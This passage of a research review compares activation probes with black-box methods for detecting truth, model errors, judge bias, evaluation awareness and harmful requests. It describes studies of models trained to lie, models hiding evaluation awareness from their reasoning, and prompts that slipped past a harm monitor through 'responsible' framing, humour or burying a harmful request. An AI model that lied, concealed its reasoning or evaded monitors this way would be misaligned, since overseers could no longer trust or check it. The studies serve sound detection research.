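The most pessimistic result uses a different label. Azizian and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets: three of general trivia, two of mathematics, one of biology and one of reading comprehension. Another language model labelled each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. The label therefore measures whether Qwen's own answer was right, not whether a given statement is true or whether Qwen believes what it wrote. A probe can predict this label well by recognising questions that Qwen tends to get wrong.

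The probes transferred among the trivia datasets but usually not between trivia, biology and mathematics. Probes trained on six datasets also had much lower AUROCs on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. A classifier with 16 small expert networks did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six.

Stricter thresholds could limit the errors, but they would also reject many correct answers. On an unfamiliar dataset, the most conservative method that Azizian and colleagues tried labelled only 9% of wrong answers as correct, but it also labelled only 24% of correct answers as correct.

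"Orthogonal" in the paper's title refers to the angles between the probes' directions. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The word is too strong, because two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A cosine of 0.4 would therefore indicate considerable overlap.

Cosines can also mislead in the other direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found pairs of truth probes with cosines near zero that transferred almost perfectly. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a probe's weights on the latter barely affect its scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test data:

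cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

For example, suppose two probes have weights a = (1, 10) and b = (1, −10), and the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the second 0.01. The probes rank examples almost identically, and their weighted cosine is +0.98. Their ordinary cosine is −0.98, which wrongly suggests that they give opposite answers.

On their datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is not very surprising, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on the target dataset and separates its true and false statements almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate with it must also do well. Computing the weighted cosine also requires a probe trained on labelled target data, so it can't be used to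 predict transfer to an unlabelled dataset. The result still shows that low ordinary cosines are poor evidence for separate representations of truth. But the drops in AUROC that Azizian and colleagues measured don't depend on cosines, so they still need an explanation.

Bao and colleagues got much better results when they transferred probes from statements to questions. Using Llama-3.1-8B, they trained probes on simple statements and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. These probes generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on MMLU itself.

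The labels may account for part of the difference. In the datasets that Azizian and colleagues used, a question's difficulty could predict the label, so a probe may learn what makes a trivia question hard, which would not help it with arithmetic. Bao and colleagues' data lacked this cue because they paired each MMLU question with one correct and one incorrect answer.

Bao and colleagues also ran one test of the statement-trained probe on the model's own answers. They sampled 20 answers to each of a set of trivia questions and kept those the probe scored as true, which raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. By their figures, the probe discarded about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. This is useful but far from the near-perfect scores on simple statements.

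### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested whether probes transfer across more varied kinds of truth. They had Gemini 3 Pro write about 1,200 statements of each of four kinds: definitional ("a triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical and fictional ("Peter Pan can fly"). For a fifth kind, ethical truth, they adapted 4,000 short examples from an existing dataset. They trained logistic-regression probes on activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B.

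Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of statements worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. Garg's floors don't cover these datasets. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that statements written by a language model may contain spurious cues.

The same probes failed on two datasets of lies, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In the sycophancy dataset, the model first answers a science or mathematics question on its own. It then sees the question again with a biography of the user, such as a professor of physics, and the user's preferred answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, Ying and colleagues label it a lie. In the matching honest example, the user prefers the model's first answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish the lies from the honest answers.

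Chat training seems to make it harder for truth probes to transfer to sycophancy. In Llama-70B, a probe trained on the other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence is a correlation, and in the Qwen models the effect appeared only with a stronger penalty on large weights.

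In the other dataset of lies, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Ying and colleagues count a false statement as honest, because it is what the user asked for, and a true statement as a lie. They call this expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, well below chance.

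An AUROC of 0.28 is consistent with a probe that partly tracks literal truth, but with the sign reversed by the labels. A probe that tracked only literal truth would score near 0. With the training and test datasets swapped, such a probe should also score near 0 on the expectation-inverted data, while one that tracks only whether a statement fits the request should score near 1. The observed AUROC of 0.55 is between these values.

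When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets, it did well on each of them. They conclude that one direction works across all the datasets, but that training on a single dataset fails to find it. The joint probe must use information about what the prompt asked for as well as literal truth, because it has to score true statements higher on the five kinds of truth and false statements higher on the expectation-inverted data.

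### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Ying and colleagues put the user request "Please tell me a fact" before every statement in their training data for four of the five kinds of truth. True statements therefore also comply with the request. A probe trained on this data could be detecting truth, compliance, or a mixture of the two, and testing it on similar data cannot distinguish these possibilities.

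*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied this ambiguity in a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should tell to an ally but reverse for a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe trained only on those conversations gets the same labels for both. In conversations with rivals, they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer is 1 minus its AUROC for the true bit.

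Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still contained the true bit, and the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had learned to hide it.

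The game has the same structure as negation, a parallel Jayabahu draws with the findings of Bürger and colleagues. The rival corresponds to the word "not", and the prescribed answer corresponds to the coordinate that reverses under negation. Adding rivals to the training data works for the same reason as adding negated statements.

A second experiment shows that a probe can get a perfect score in ordinary validation and still fail on different data. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals and trained two probes with different wordings of the instruction. When tested on one of these wordings, both probes were 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies, but in conversations with rivals one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

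Coinciding labels don't always cause a reversal. Two models in the study gave rivals the same bit whatever the secret was, and the probes trained on allies still had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit. What a probe measures depends on other properties of the model as well as the training labels.

The successful repair may partly reflect more training data, because the probe trained on both roles had about twice as many examples and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. The prompt also contains the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input, which a person or an LLM judge could read too. In a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two queues, the probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which suggests that it isn't just reading copied text. But no model lied reliably in that version.

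Coinciding labels are a plausible explanation for the expectation-inverted result, because a probe that gives truth and compliance equal weight would score near chance there. They fit Azizian and colleagues' results less well, since the task in those datasets is always to answer correctly. Jayabahu doesn't claim that coinciding labels explain the failures in other studies.

### One truth direction, several, or a spectrum?

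The evidence for a single general truth direction includes transfers that would be hard to explain without one, such as from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary, or from sums to cities. Each of the main failures can also be explained without rejecting that direction. Probes on early layers use activations from before the model has finished processing the sentence. Small models may not represent truth consistently. The labels for sycophancy, expectation-inverted lying and correct answers track something other than the literal truth of a statement. On this view, one direction represents literal truth, and probes miss it when the training data or the layer is badly chosen.

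A joint probe can work on every task even if each task has its own, unrelated truth direction. Suppose there are seven tasks, each with a truth direction at right angles to the others, and in each task truth affects the activations only along that task's direction. A probe trained on one task then has an AUROC of 0.5 on the other six. A joint probe that sums the seven directions still separates true from false in every task, because the six irrelevant directions add only noise. If d′ is 8 for each task's own probe, it is 8/√7, or about 3.0, for the sum, which gives an AUROC of 0.98.

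Azizian and colleagues found that adding up the weights of their seven probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets, and only slightly worse than using each task's own probe. They interpret this as evidence of separate directions, but one could equally interpret it as evidence of a single direction that works for all seven tasks.

Ying and colleagues propose that a single model contains a spectrum of directions, from general to partly shared to task-specific. They found a direction that works on all their datasets, removed it from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first five directions all worked across the datasets. The accuracy of the first ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test in which the model lies about insider trading. After removing the shared directions, they still found others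 that were accurate on one dataset and near chance on the rest.

They also erased everything a linear probe could use to identify one kind of truth. After that, probes trained on another kind still worked perfectly on their own data, but now transferred to some datasets and failed on others. This is good evidence that different kinds of truth share only some directions, which neither simpler view predicts.

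The spectrum view is also the hardest of the three to refute, because it allows almost any pattern of successes and failures. Ying and colleagues raise the possibility that the most general directions are sums of narrower ones. When they added the narrower directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one rose by about 5% on average, while adding the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, and the questions tested only factual knowledge, which favoured the narrower directions.

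For simple factual statements, a single direction is a good approximation in a capable model at a suitable layer. Across everything researchers have labelled as truth or honesty, the spectrum fits best. The most useful way to distinguish a shared direction from a sum of separate ones is to train a probe on many kinds of truth and test it on a kind left out of training. A shared direction should still work on the missing kind, while a sum should fall to chance. Results so far depend on which kind is missing. Probes for literal truth usually pass, but training on several kinds of truth gave an AUROC of only 0.62 on sycophancy.

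## Can a probe predict a model's own errors and behaviour better than its outputs do?

A probe usually predicts a model's errors better than the model's output probabilities do when the test data resembles the probe's training data. Under distribution shift, an ordinary probe can lose this advantage. In the most thorough comparison, the most robust internal method checked whether the model was using the same mechanism that produces its correct answers on familiar prompts. Few other studies report how a black-box method performs on the same shifted data as the probe.

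Probes should be well suited to predicting a model's errors, because whether the model makes an error depends on the model as well as the text. But someone who can only query the model also has several ways to estimate how reliable its answer is.

### The black-box rivals

Suppose the company's chatbot names the capital of Australia, and the company wants to know whether the answer is right. The cheapest method uses the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer:

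confidence = (1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ)

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability of the i-th of n tokens. This works best for short answers, because a long answer could be worded in many ways and the probability of one wording is a poor guide to whether its content is correct.

Another method is to ask the question several times and measure how much the answers agree. Semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing and computes −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of answers in group j. Ten answers of "Canberra" give an entropy of 0, while five of "Canberra", three of "Sydney" and two of "Melbourne" give 1.03. The method requires generating several full answers. It also misses errors that the model makes every time, since ten answers of "Sydney" also give 0.

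The company can also ask the chatbot whether its answer is right, or give the answer to a second model, which may have more accurate information and so catch an error the chatbot makes consistently. A strong second model could outperform any probe here, because a probe can at best detect what the chatbot internally represents as true. None of the error-prediction studies below compares probes with a strong second model.

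### Checking for the variables behind a correct answer

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) starts from tasks for which researchers have at least a partial account of how a model finds the answer. One task gives Llama-3-8B-Instruct a city and asks for its country. According to the account for this task, the model processes the city, computes the country and then outputs it. The country is a causal variable, because changing it inside the model changes the answer.

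To find where the model stores this variable, the researchers look for a small subspace of the activations and swap its contents between two prompts:

h_new = (I − QᵀQ) h_base + QᵀQ h_source

QᵀQ h is the part of an activation h that lies in the subspace. The new activation combines this part from the source prompt with the rest from the base prompt. If the base prompt is about Paris and the source prompt is about Lima, swapping the right subspace makes the model output "Peru" for the Paris prompt. The search adjusts Q to make these swaps produce the predicted answer as often as possible.

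The method they call counterfactual simulation tests whether the model is using the variable on a new prompt. Suppose the model answers "Canada" to a question about Toronto. The method copies the country subspace from this prompt into k other prompts that the model answers correctly, and computes

score = (number of altered prompts that now give "Canada") / k

A score of 9/10 suggests that the answer came from the country variable, so it is probably right. If the model had answered "Suriname", perhaps because the prompt's examples were all Surinamese cities, but the altered prompts still gave "Canada", the score would be 0. The method would then predict an error, because the answer didn't come from the usual mechanism.

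Value probing trains a linear classifier to read the variable, here the country, directly from the subspace, and uses the classifier's highest class probability as the score. A probability of 0.97 for Canada suggests a reliable answer, while 0.40 for Canada and 0.35 for the United States suggests a doubtful one. Value probing needs no altered runs and, like counterfactual simulation, no examples of wrong answers.

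The other four tasks are finding the name that appears only once in a sentence, checking whether a price falls in a range, answering MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. Huang and colleagues shifted each task in two ways without changing the correct method. For example, they replaced American names with those of Chinese poets, changed the currency symbol, and added a false option to the exam questions. Every test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

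The rivals were output confidence and ordinary probes, which are logistic regressions trained on right and wrong answers. Averaging the published AUROCs gives:

| Method | Familiar prompts, 5 tasks | Shifted prompts, 10 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first tokens | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary probe on the last prompt token | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary probe on the causal variables | 0.90 | 0.78 |
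| Value probing | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Counterfactual simulation averaged 0.90 on familiar prompts and was the best method in eight of the ten shifted settings. According to Huang and colleagues, it improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

The ordinary probe on the last token beat confidence by 0.08 AUROC on familiar prompts, but lost that lead under shift. On a rephrased version of the name task, its AUROC was 0.44, below chance. Training the same kind of probe on the causal variables raised AUROC by an average of 0.11 in six shifted settings. It made no difference for MMLU and Harry Potter, where the causal variable is already at the last token.

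Confidence got worse as the shift grew. In one test, Huang and colleagues put two example cities from a single country into the prompt and then asked about a city elsewhere:

| Country of the example cities | Model's accuracy | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| India | 85% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.74 | 0.93 |

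The model's confidence did just as well as the probe on Vietnamese examples, which hardly lowered the model's accuracy. The researchers selected shifts that noticeably lowered accuracy, so confidence probably performs at its worst in their ten settings.

The model's confidence was a fairly strong baseline on tasks with short answers. On the price task, where the model writes freely, the probability of its "yes" or "no" predicted errors no better than chance, even on familiar prompts. The study doesn't test repeated sampling or asking the model to judge its own answers. The price and name tasks are useful for studying probes but aren't practical applications of them, because a short program could compute the correct answers and catch every error.

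The main limitation of counterfactual simulation is that it requires knowing how the model solves the task, and nobody knows this for a chatbot answering arbitrary customer questions. MMLU's 57 subjects share little beyond their multiple-choice format, and on familiar MMLU questions the method scored 0.785, while confidence scored 0.810.

### Models trained to answer wrongly

In an earlier paper, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. For Bob, for example, a sum counts as true if its first digit is one too high, so the model accepts 31 + 24 = 65. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

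The researchers trained linear probes on prompts with Alice, where the correct answer and the model's answer coincide, and tested them on prompts with Bob, where they often differ. The training data therefore fit either answer, as in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals. Like Garg, the researchers measured the share of the gap between a floor and a ceiling that the probe covered. The floor was the AUROC of a probe trained to imitate Bob's answers, and the ceiling was the AUROC of a probe for correct answers on Alice's prompts. The best probes covered 89% of this gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probes covered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

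These probes read each prompt twice, once with each possible answer added. Ordinary logistic regression on the last token of the question recovered 68% in the harder test.

Probes on middle layers usually predicted the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes predicted the model's wrong answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose validation AUROC came close to the best layer's. Choosing a layer this way requires no labelled examples from Bob.

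An anomaly detector built from the probe scores of all layers learns the usual pattern of scores on Alice's easy questions and flags prompts that deviate from it. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

The black-box baseline in this experiment was the model's own answer, which was weak by design. A search for the word "Bob" would beat the anomaly detector, and replacing "Bob" with "Alice" would usually get the correct answer from the model. Both methods require knowing the trigger, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know. The experiment is good evidence that a probe can recover knowledge that the model's output doesn't reveal, but not that it does so better than a serious attempt to question the model. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained a model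 to hide a secret word, and both black-box and internal methods recovered it.

### Predicting success before the model answers

Predicting a model's errors before it writes anything could save money, because a company could send only the hard questions to an expensive model. Methods that examine an answer come too late for this. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations from the end of the prompt to predict whether the model would solve a mathematics or programming problem. The text-only baselines were question length and TF-IDF, a word count that gives rare words more weight.

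| Model and task | Problems solved | AUROC, probe | AUROC, TF-IDF | AUROC, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 53% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, low reasoning | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, high reasoning | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, programming | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
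| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, programming | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

In the first two rows, success means that a single answer is right. For GPT-OSS, it means that the most common of five answers is right, and for programming, it means that at least one of five is right. The probe usually predicted success best, but its lead on programming was small, and a crude text feature did better in two rows.

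The probe also got worse as GPT-OSS reasoned for longer, perhaps because longer reasoning leaves more of the outcome undecided at the point where the probe is applied. At high reasoning effort, a small neural network did better than the linear probe, with an AUROC of 0.76, so some of the information was still there in a form that a linear probe couldn't use.

The probes predicted human difficulty better than the model's own chance of success. On 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results, the rank correlation between probe scores and human difficulty was 0.83 to 0.87. For the model's own success rate, it was 0.40 to 0.64. TF-IDF reached 0.72 to 0.74 on human difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 on the model's success. A good part of the signal these probes use could therefore be a property of the problem, which text-based methods other than TF-IDF might also detect.

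These baselines were weak. A text classifier fine-tuned on the same successes and failures would have been a much better test, as would asking the model to estimate its chance of success. Lugoloobi and colleagues rule out asking because of the cost of generating a reply. They also did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on programming. When they used the probes to choose among five models or reasoning settings, they matched the best one's accuracy on the MATH benchmark at about 70% lower cost, and did better there than a router that uses text embeddings.

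Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, compared a detector of factual errors with a stronger black-box rival, semantic entropy. Their detector is a small neural network that reads a middle layer, either for the question alone or for the question and answer together. GPT-4o supplied the training labels by comparing the model's answers with reference answers. These are the AUROCs for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct:

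| Dataset | Semantic entropy | DRIFT, question only | DRIFT, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| NQ-Open | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| WebQuestions | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Across three models and four datasets, DRIFT outperformed semantic entropy in all 12 cases when given the answer, and in 11 when given only the question. The comparison somewhat favours DRIFT because it is trained on labelled answers to questions from the same dataset, and the researchers report results from its best layer in each case. Semantic entropy needs no labels.

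To test transfer, Bhatnagar and colleagues fixed the layer, trained each detector on one dataset and tested it on the others. AUROCs were mostly between 0.72 and 0.88 for the detector that reads only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 for the one that also reads the answer. They don't report baseline scores for these tests, but semantic entropy uses no training data, so its scores of 0.74 to 0.81 in the table are a fair comparison. Under transfer, the question-only detector's lead over semantic entropy is uncertain, while the detector that reads answers probably keeps most of its lead.

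This transfer looks better than what Azizian and colleagues found, but their probes also transferred among trivia datasets, and three of DRIFT's four datasets consist of short factual questions.

### When the model is a judge

When an LLM judge compares two responses, swapping their order can change which one it prefers. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) trained linear probes to predict these flips from the activation just before the judge's first verdict. They used 534 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a benchmark for LLM judges.

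The baseline for the probes was a classifier that combines six features: the judge's stated confidence, the signed and absolute difference between the scores it gives the two possible verdicts, the signed and absolute difference between the responses' lengths, and the judge's choice. The probes were then applied, without retraining, to 1,802 comparisons from another benchmark, MT-Bench.

| Judge | AUROC, combined features | AUROC, probe | AUROC, probe on MT-Bench |
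|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

When Shaik and colleagues compared only pairs on which the judge had made the same choice, the probe's lead on JudgeBench grew to between 0.108 and 0.126. The lead therefore doesn't come only from information about which response the judge chose.

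The probes transferred well, but the study doesn't report how the combined features did on MT-Bench, so it can't establish that activations transfer better. The combined features are a reasonable baseline among methods that need little compute. Judging each pair in both orders is a much stronger baseline because it identifies every flip under the same settings, but it requires a second judgment for every pair. The study doesn't measure how many of those second judgments the probe would make unnecessary.

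Language models used as judges also react to irrelevant cues, such as a note that "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful" or a false claim about who wrote an answer. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a probe can predict when such cues will make the judge, Llama-3.1-8B, lower its score by at least one point out of ten. The probe is a logistic regression trained on how far the activation at each layer lies along directions associated with bias.

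This simple classifier had an AUROC of 0.85 on familiar benchmarks and 0.82 on three unseen ones. A more flexible classifier, which used decision trees and additional features of the activations, scored 0.93 on the familiar benchmarks but only 0.75 on the unseen ones. The text-only baseline, a language model prompted to detect the problem without training, scored 0.63.

That baseline was weak because it had no labelled examples and no information about how this judge behaves, while the probe was trained on the judge's actual score changes. The unseen benchmarks also had new questions but the same seven kinds of cue. A text classifier trained on the probe's training examples could have learned which kinds of cue lower this judge's scores, and it might have transferred just as well.

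### Recognising a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being evaluated, and black-box signs of this recognition can conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

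To get a label for each prompt, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated, and to omit any mention of being evaluated from its written reasoning. They then tested whether methods that use the model's internals could predict the symbol before it appeared. They built every method on the original model, which had not been trained to use the symbol.

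Some of the linear probes were contrastive directions, derived from pairs of prompts that state the situation, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The others were trained using the original model's reasoning traces that mentioned a test. The researchers also tried the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words, and Activation Oracles, which are copies of the model trained to answer questions about an activation.

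The table gives AUROCs from just before the model starts to reason, when the methods generally did best. WildChat contains real conversations with chatbots, and BBH is a set of reasoning problems.

| Benchmark | Best probe | A contrastive direction | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.477 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
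| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The best probe reached a median of only 0.661 and was near chance on two of the four benchmarks. All four contrastive directions scored below chance on WildChat and had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. Even the better figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested ten probes, 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens and 18 versions of the Activation Oracle, and picked the best of each by their results on these same benchmarks.

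A direction that changes a behaviour when added to the activations is not necessarily a good detector of that behaviour. On EvalAwareBench, adding the contrastive direction in the table raised the share of answers with the symbol from 11.7% to 56.4%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.2%, yet its AUROC there was 0.494. Huang and colleagues likewise found variables in early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly.

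These probes had a harder task than the error-prediction probes because they had no labelled examples of the target behaviour and were applied to a fine-tuned model instead of the one they were built on. The label is also imperfect, because the symbol tends to appear on prompts that look like exam questions but not on those where the original model remarked on the intent behind a request. A probe that correctly detected the second kind of awareness would score lower.

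The main comparison includes no text-only baseline. On BBH, however, Donnelly and colleagues found that the prompt's first word, either "Answer" or "Make", predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. That is higher than any score in the table, so at least on this benchmark, a classifier using only that word would have beaten every internal method at that position.

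## Do probes match language-model classifiers at spotting harmful or high-stakes requests?

On average, good probes do about as well as medium-sized language models prompted to classify requests, but the best prompted models do better on unfamiliar data. Probes and LLM judges also tend to misclassify different requests, so a monitor that combines them can outperform either one while using a small fraction of the judge's compute. The evidence here is stronger than for SAE probes because several studies tested text-based classifiers on the same shifted data as the probes, while the DeepMind test of harmful intent did not.

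### From synthetic conversations to real ones

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes to detect high-stakes conversations using about 8,000 synthetic texts. GPT-4o generated the texts in pairs meant to differ mainly in their stakes. In one pair, a coastal town asks how to stop a chemical plant from dumping waste, and a teacher asks how to revive interest in a school compost project.

The training texts average about 100 tokens. The test data came from six other datasets, five of which contain text by real people. GPT-4o labelled these examples too. The researchers then removed ambiguous cases and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples.

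| Dataset | Content | Average tokens | Result for the probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with an assistant, many about harmful requests | 276 | AUROC 0.95 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful answers | 23 | AUROC 0.90, better than every text-based method except prompted Llama-3.3-70B |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 170 | Worse than nearly every text-based method |
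| MT Samples | Medical reports | 785 | Similar to text-based methods |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 328 | Similar to text-based methods |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses tools | 804 | Similar to text-based methods |

The attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC above 0.99 on new synthetic texts and averaged 0.916 on the six datasets. Given the two scores in the table, its average on the other four must be about 0.91.

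Prompted judges had these average AUROCs on the same six datasets:

| Judge | Verdict after written reasoning | Immediate verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.960 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.928 | 0.970 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.955 | 0.945 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.959 | 0.908 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.901 | 0.916 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives lower figures for two of the judges that answer immediately, 0.877 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.929 for Llama-3.3-70B. Depending on which figures are used, the probe ties with or beats the 8-billion-parameter judge and is slightly or clearly behind the 70-billion-parameter one. Several judges that reason before answering score well above the probe, but they are slow and use a lot of compute.

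The fairest comparison is with language models fine-tuned on the same synthetic texts as the probe. Llama-3.1-8B did better than the probe, while Gemma-3-12B did worse. Gemma's result depended heavily on training settings. On ToolACE's development data, changing the batch size moved its AUROC from below 0.7 to about 0.9. So reading the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model had no clear advantage over fine-tuning a much smaller model. A word-count classifier trained on the same texts did far worse than the probe, so vocabulary alone can't explain the probe's transfer.

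The probe looks weaker at a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best text-based method caught 55%. Neither rate is high enough for a monitor that blocks users directly.

GPT-4o's labels probably favour the trained methods, because probes and fine-tuned classifiers can learn how GPT-4o applies the term "high-stakes", while a prompted judge relies on its own interpretation. The researchers' hand labels matched GPT-4o's 87% of the time overall but only 75% on Aya Redteaming. Removing ambiguous cases also makes the test easier than real traffic.

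The probe's main advantage is cost, since even an 8-billion-parameter judge needs about a million times as much computation per token. The gap grows with the length of the text. For a text of S tokens, McKenzie and colleagues estimate that Llama-3.3-70B needs

1.4 × 10¹¹ · S + 1.3 × 10⁶ · S²

operations. The second term comes from the model's attention mechanism, which compares each token with earlier ones. It is negligible for ordinary conversations but equals the first term at about 107,000 tokens. An attention probe doesn't have this problem. Kramár and colleagues show that it can update its score with each new token by keeping only a running average and a running total of the weights.

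### Adding target data, and the known false alarms

Four of the six datasets have a development portion. McKenzie and colleagues took a probe trained on the synthetic texts and continued training it on examples from these portions. As few as 32 examples improved the average AUROC, and with more the probe overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Even with 256 examples, a probe trained on them alone did worse than one trained on the synthetic texts first.

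For the chatbot company, this is a good reason to label a few dozen of its own requests. It isn't evidence that activations generalize better than text, because the researchers didn't give the same examples to the fine-tuned classifiers. Extra training on target data also makes the distribution shift smaller.

The researchers also wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand and found several ways to mislead the probe:

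- A user who collected a food order through the emergency exit triggered a false alarm, which disappeared without the word "emergency".
- A request that described money laundering as "responsible" got past the probe.
- Humour sometimes lowered the score of a high-stakes prompt.
- So did putting a harmful request after a harmless one, such as a travel plan for Barcelona followed by instructions for harassing people.

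"Emergency" was also one of the words that best predicted a high-stakes label in the synthetic texts, so the false alarm seems to come from a spurious cue that remained after the researchers tried to remove such words.

An attention probe can also miss a harmful word by giving it too little weight. In one example, "jammer" had a high score, but the probe gave most of its attention to "research" and "purposes", whose scores were low, so it classified the request as low-stakes.

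On the Mental Health dataset, the probes often flagged short posts that lack context, such as a question about a schedule. On ToolACE, they missed cases where the stakes depend on the setting. For example, looking up a stock price is routine, but it can be high-stakes when an agent supplies prices to a trading company.

### Requests for help with cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on a harder problem, with more kinds of shift. Their probes read activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests often closely resemble legitimate security work, since a defender and an attacker may both ask how a particular break-in worked.

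The table shows the kinds of data used to train the probes and choose their thresholds, followed by error rates in percent. Flash is Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a judge. The selected probe is the one chosen for further experiments.

| Test data | In training | In threshold choice | Flash | Selected probe | Mean-pooled linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs flagged** | | | | | |
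| Ordinary short requests | Yes | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| Ordinary long inputs | No | No | 0.7 | 1.23 | 0.5 |
| Short security questions | Yes | No | 14.09 | 6.71 | 11.41 |
| Security conversations | Yes | No | 19.67 | 11.48 | 8.20 |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short requests | Yes | Yes | 8.58 | 8.58 | 13.69 |
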